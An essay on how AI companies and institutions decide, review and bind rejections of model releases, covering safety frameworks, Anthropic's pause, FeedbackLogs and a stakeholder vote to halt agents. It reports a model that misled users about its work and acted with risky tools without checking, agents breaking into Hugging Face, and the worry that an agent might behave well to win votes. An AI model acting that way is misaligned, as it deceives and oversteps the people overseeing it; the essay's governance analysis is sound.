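The clearest later evidence on that promise is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than its predecessor, handled complex jobs by itself and was less likely to give up on work, but that it sometimes misled users about what it had done or went ahead with a task without checking with them, even when using outside tools was risky. The company concluded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also attributes the decision to safety.

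OpenAI blocked the launch because of these faults of behaviour, despite the gains in ability, and to that extent it kept its word. But the case doesn't test the harder part of the promise. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the new model did worse than the old one on two safety evaluations, so the numbers supported a rejection. In April 2025 the numbers had supported release, and only the testers' impressions gave reason to reject it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the 2026 decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers voiced, but nobody has shown that those concerns would have been enough if the evaluations had looked good.

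Outside pressure may have made the decision easier. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. A release that went wrong that week would have been unusually damaging.

It is also unclear how final the rejection was. News reports in September described the model as scrapped, but according to Inc. Russia's summary, OpenAI's November 18 statement called the decision a delay while developers brought the model up to the company's safety standards. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI hopes to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model. This makes the decision more like a request for revision. Revising a faulty model is fine as long as the new version has to pass the tests that the old one failed and someone outside the team that revised it checks the results.

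### Who decides at AI companies

The largest developers describe their release decisions in published safety frameworks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents, and the table describes versions from 2025.

| Framework | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
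| OpenAI, April 2025 | An internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a person the chief executive names | The board |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Internal teams and outside experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named, but the board and a separate trust must hear of a decision to proceed before it takes effect |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Safety staff, who prepare the case for release | Internal governance bodies, such as a safety council | Nobody named |

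In all three, the people who know most about a model's faults mainly advise, and executives or bodies inside the company make the final decision. OpenAI's framework is the clearest about a second opinion. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted in October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The value of this power depends on whether the committee learns of a problem before the launch and has enough technical help to form its own view.

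None of the three frameworks gives users, or anyone else a release might harm, a way to appeal. Employees can report a suspected breach of the rules. But an employee who thinks a model meets the rules but is still dangerous has no breach to report, and must persuade the executives.

The frameworks also focus on severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A flattering chatbot falls outside those categories, so the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o couldn't have used such a framework to stop it. OpenAI's promise to treat behaviour as a reason to block a launch was meant to cover such cases.

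A company can also rewrite its framework. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a case from May 2025. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into safety levels and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, including both the dangerous abilities that would put a model at level 4 and the tests that would give early warning of them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections, its policy included thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document on its website but hadn't highlighted it in its main list of revisions. Changing a policy can be sensible, since the people who wrote the first version knew less, but a safety reviewer could no longer hold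 the company to its original promise.

### Anthropic's pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, those at the leading edge of ability. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the pause to safeguards that aren't yet strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and it will test waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei wrote of "costly delays" and said that no particular security or safety risk had prompted the company to postpone training.

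These steps are substantial, but Anthropic can end them whenever it chooses. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that training could start later still "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", so the company will judge its own readiness.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It also points out that Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in an October 26 filing, before its shares began trading, and that the models it had ready to sell came out on schedule, two of them on November 9. The post grants that the company probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also mentions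 a larger sacrifice, in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and, by Amodei's estimate, lost much of a lead of several months. So the company does sometimes reject its own releases to its own disadvantage, but outsiders can't tell when it should have rejected one and didn't.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles, including mandatory testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Under the proposal's most important power, if a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, officials could use a defined procedure to block its general release, and also its training or use inside the company (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). This would let people outside the company reject a release, but as of December 2026 it is only a proposal.

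### Staff concerns and outside auditors

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be safely released, and that some think training should stop. Several sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Anonymous sources can't show how common these views are. But if the sources are even roughly right, many well-informed reviewers doubt that their rejection of a release would hold.

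Keeping a model from the public doesn't stop the company from using it. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the most serious incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training. A committee that only votes on public releases would therefore act too late to prevent this kind of harm. OpenAI has begun to add earlier controls. Inc. Russia describes one, called Control Room, which tracks the computing jobs that models run inside the company and lets staff stop them quickly.

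AI companies are starting to admit outside reviewers, though mostly without giving them a veto over releases. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that in September 2026 Amodei promised to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Evaluators have since started work at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but argues that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory tests and audits will have "teeth", since the major companies already test their models before release.

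Anthropic and several other top AI companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with President Trump in which they commit to police their own models, Scripps News reports. Amodei says the accord calls for industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's decision to let in evaluators.

An outside auditor could find out whether a company followed its own rules, which the public cannot do now. But if the company hires the auditor, and presumably can replace it, the auditor has a reason to avoid criticizing the company. A critical audit stops a release only if some rule makes release depend on the audit. Without such a rule, the audit is advice, like the testers' doubts about GPT-4o, though it is harder to overlook.

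### A record of what people asked for

People outside the company have even less influence, and often can't find out what happened to their objections. Barker, Kallina and colleagues (2023), in *FeedbackLogs*, propose a record for this purpose. A FeedbackLog starts with a description of the data, the model and the measures of its performance, and ends with the same description after all the changes. In between is an entry for each consultation, which covers:

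- whom the developers asked, why, and what they showed them
- what those people said
- which changes the developers considered, at what stage of the work, and why they chose or rejected each one
- what effect each change had on the model's performance

In one example, a national healthcare body was developing a chatbot for asthma patients. A clinician supplied a list of questions that come up in consultations. The team considered fine-tuning the model on the list or adding it to the chatbot's requirements. Fine-tuning gave unstable results, so the team changed the requirements. The log records the rejected option and the reason for rejecting it.

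Another log, for an imagined car-maker, uses real test results. A regulator requires an image-recognition model to get more than 50% right on a set of vehicle pictures chosen to be difficult, and the model scores 34%. No single change is enough, but a larger network combined with a different way of mixing the training images reaches 55%. The log records the rejection, the repair and the new score, which anyone can compare with the requirement.

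The regulator's objection bound the developers because they needed its approval, not because of the log. Barker and colleagues let developers decline to act on feedback as long as they justify their inaction. Requiring a justification is still useful. If OpenAI had kept such a log in April 2025, it would have had to write down that testers had doubts, that it considered holding back the update, and that it went ahead because users liked the model. Someone on the board might then have asked why users' approval was enough to decide whether the model was too flattering.

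The proposal depends on developers consulting the right people, describing the model to them fairly and keeping an honest record. Someone with some influence must also read the log, since developers won't be embarrassed by a record that only the product team sees. Barker and colleagues have tried the idea only on a small scale, by interviewing three practitioners, collecting partial logs from three industry projects and building a prototype tool. The practitioners expected the logs to help with audits and with tracing old mistakes, but two thought that chasing colleagues for entries could be a nuisance. The study didn't test whether a log makes developers more likely to accept an objection.

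### Letting stakeholders start and stop an agent

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a direct way for affected people to stop a deployed AI agent. The agent can run only for a fixed period at a time. Before each period, people who want it to run commit some of a special currency to authorising it, and people who want it stopped commit theirs to halting it. The agent has no currency and cannot vote.

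The amounts on each side don't simply add up. If the contributions on one side are c₁, c₂ and so on, that side's support is

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

which favours many small contributors over one large one. In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 each. The square root of 4 is 2, so their support is (5 × 2)² = 100. One objector gives 36, which counts as 36. The supporters win, although together they gave only 20.

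The agent needs a minimum level of support and a sufficient lead over the objectors to start. The lead required to continue in later periods can be smaller, so that the agent doesn't switch on and off with every slight change of opinion. Suppose the required lead is 50 to start and 20 to continue (both numbers are invented). The agent starts with a lead of 64. In the next period a second objector gives 9, which raises the opposition to (6 + 3)² = 81. The lead falls to 19, so the agent has to stop.

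The result then controls the agent's computing power. If the supporters win, the agent receives a digitally signed licence for a certain amount of computing, which is the smaller of two quantities:

min(Γ, ρ(S⁺ − S⁻))

S⁺ is the support for running the agent, S⁻ is the support for halting it, and ρ converts the lead of S⁺ over S⁻ into computing power. Γ is a safety ceiling that outside experts certify and no amount of support can raise. The chips would not run the agent once the licence was used up or expired. The most attractive part of the design is that this halt doesn't need the company's cooperation.

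The company also deposits a bond. If an independent process confirms that the agent caused harm, the bond goes to the objectors who were harmed. In return, the company's liability is limited to the bond as long as the agent stays within its licence. Chandra and colleagues include this limit because they accept that few companies would otherwise give outsiders the power to stop a product. They expect adoption mainly where a regulator requires it or where the users own the agent together, though a laboratory could use a simpler version internally.

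If the agent runs under this scheme, the objectors' contributions help pay for its computing and oversight, along with everyone else's. A person who suffers harm but never contributed to the halt gets nothing from the bond. Money still counts, though less than in an ordinary market. In the example, a single objector who could afford 100 would match all five supporters. The fairness of the vote therefore depends on how evenly people initially receive the currency.

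Another weakness is that the company running the agent sets the minimum level of support and the required leads at the start of each period. It must announce them beforehand and can't change the safety ceiling, but it could make halting difficult by choosing a very low lead for continuing. It would be better for a regulator that required this mechanism to set those numbers itself.

Chandra and colleagues consider the mechanism suitable only for agents that affect a definable group of people, whose effects are reversible and whose results outsiders can check. An agent that allocates electricity on a city's grid fits these conditions well, unlike a general chatbot. The design assumes that no one can vote twice under false names, that a trustworthy body holds the key for signing licences, and that some court or auditor can decide whether harm occurred. The central open problem, according to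 the researchers, is that an agent might influence the people who vote on it, for instance by behaving well until it has their support. They present a formal model with proofs about people's incentives, but report no trial with a real agent.

### What makes a rejection binding

The hospital committee that rejected a new version of its letter-writing model because the letters left out dose changes could face the same pressure as an AI company. A manager might want to use the version anyway because its smoother letters save doctors time. Whether the committee's decision holds depends mostly on arrangements the hospital made before the dispute.

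The committee needs the authority to reject a version without having to persuade anyone else. A written rule could prohibit any version from writing to patients without the committee's approval, and treat a missing decision as a refusal. OpenAI's testers had no such authority in 2025. They could report unease, but someone else decided how much weight to give it. The rule should also define what a rejection covers. If the manager could still use the rejected version for internal summaries that doctors rely on, patients might suffer from the same omissions.

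The people who decide on a release should not gain from it. If the manager sets the committee members' budgets, the members are not actually independent. Independence is much harder to arrange at an AI company, because the people who know the most usually work there and may own shares. OpenAI's board committee, outside auditors and a regulator are all less involved with the product than the chief executive is, but they also know less about it. Giving insiders a protected way to bring their doubts to those outsiders seems more promising than relying on either group alone.

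A written record makes a rejection harder to forget or reinterpret. The committee would note which letters failed, what share of dose changes the model missed and what result would change its mind. A resubmission then has to meet a standard that the committee set before it saw the new results. Otherwise, the manager can return every week with a slightly different version until the committee gives in. Making the record public would help further, since patients and journalists could see whether the hospital kept to it.

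The software should also enforce the committee's decision. A "rejected" label in a model registry gives little protection if the manager can start deployment by changing it to "approved". The hospital could have its software run only files that carry the committee's digital signature. Each signature is valid for one exact file, so nobody could swap in a different version after the vote. The hospital's technicians could still remove the signature check, so removing it should require two people from different departments, and the hospital should notify the committee at once.

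A release process also needs a rule for overriding a rejection, because reviewers make mistakes and circumstances change. For example, if the current model turns out to be sending letters to the wrong patients, the rejected version may be temporarily safer. The medical director could then approve it for 14 days, with written reasons, while doctors check every dose change by hand. Without such a rule, people will bypass the committee in an emergency and may keep doing so afterwards.

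The same limits should apply to changes in the rules, since rewriting a rule can have the same effect as overriding a verdict and attracts less attention. The hospital could apply any change to the committee's powers only to versions submitted after the change. The manager could still argue for a weaker rule, but couldn't use it to release the version the committee had just rejected.
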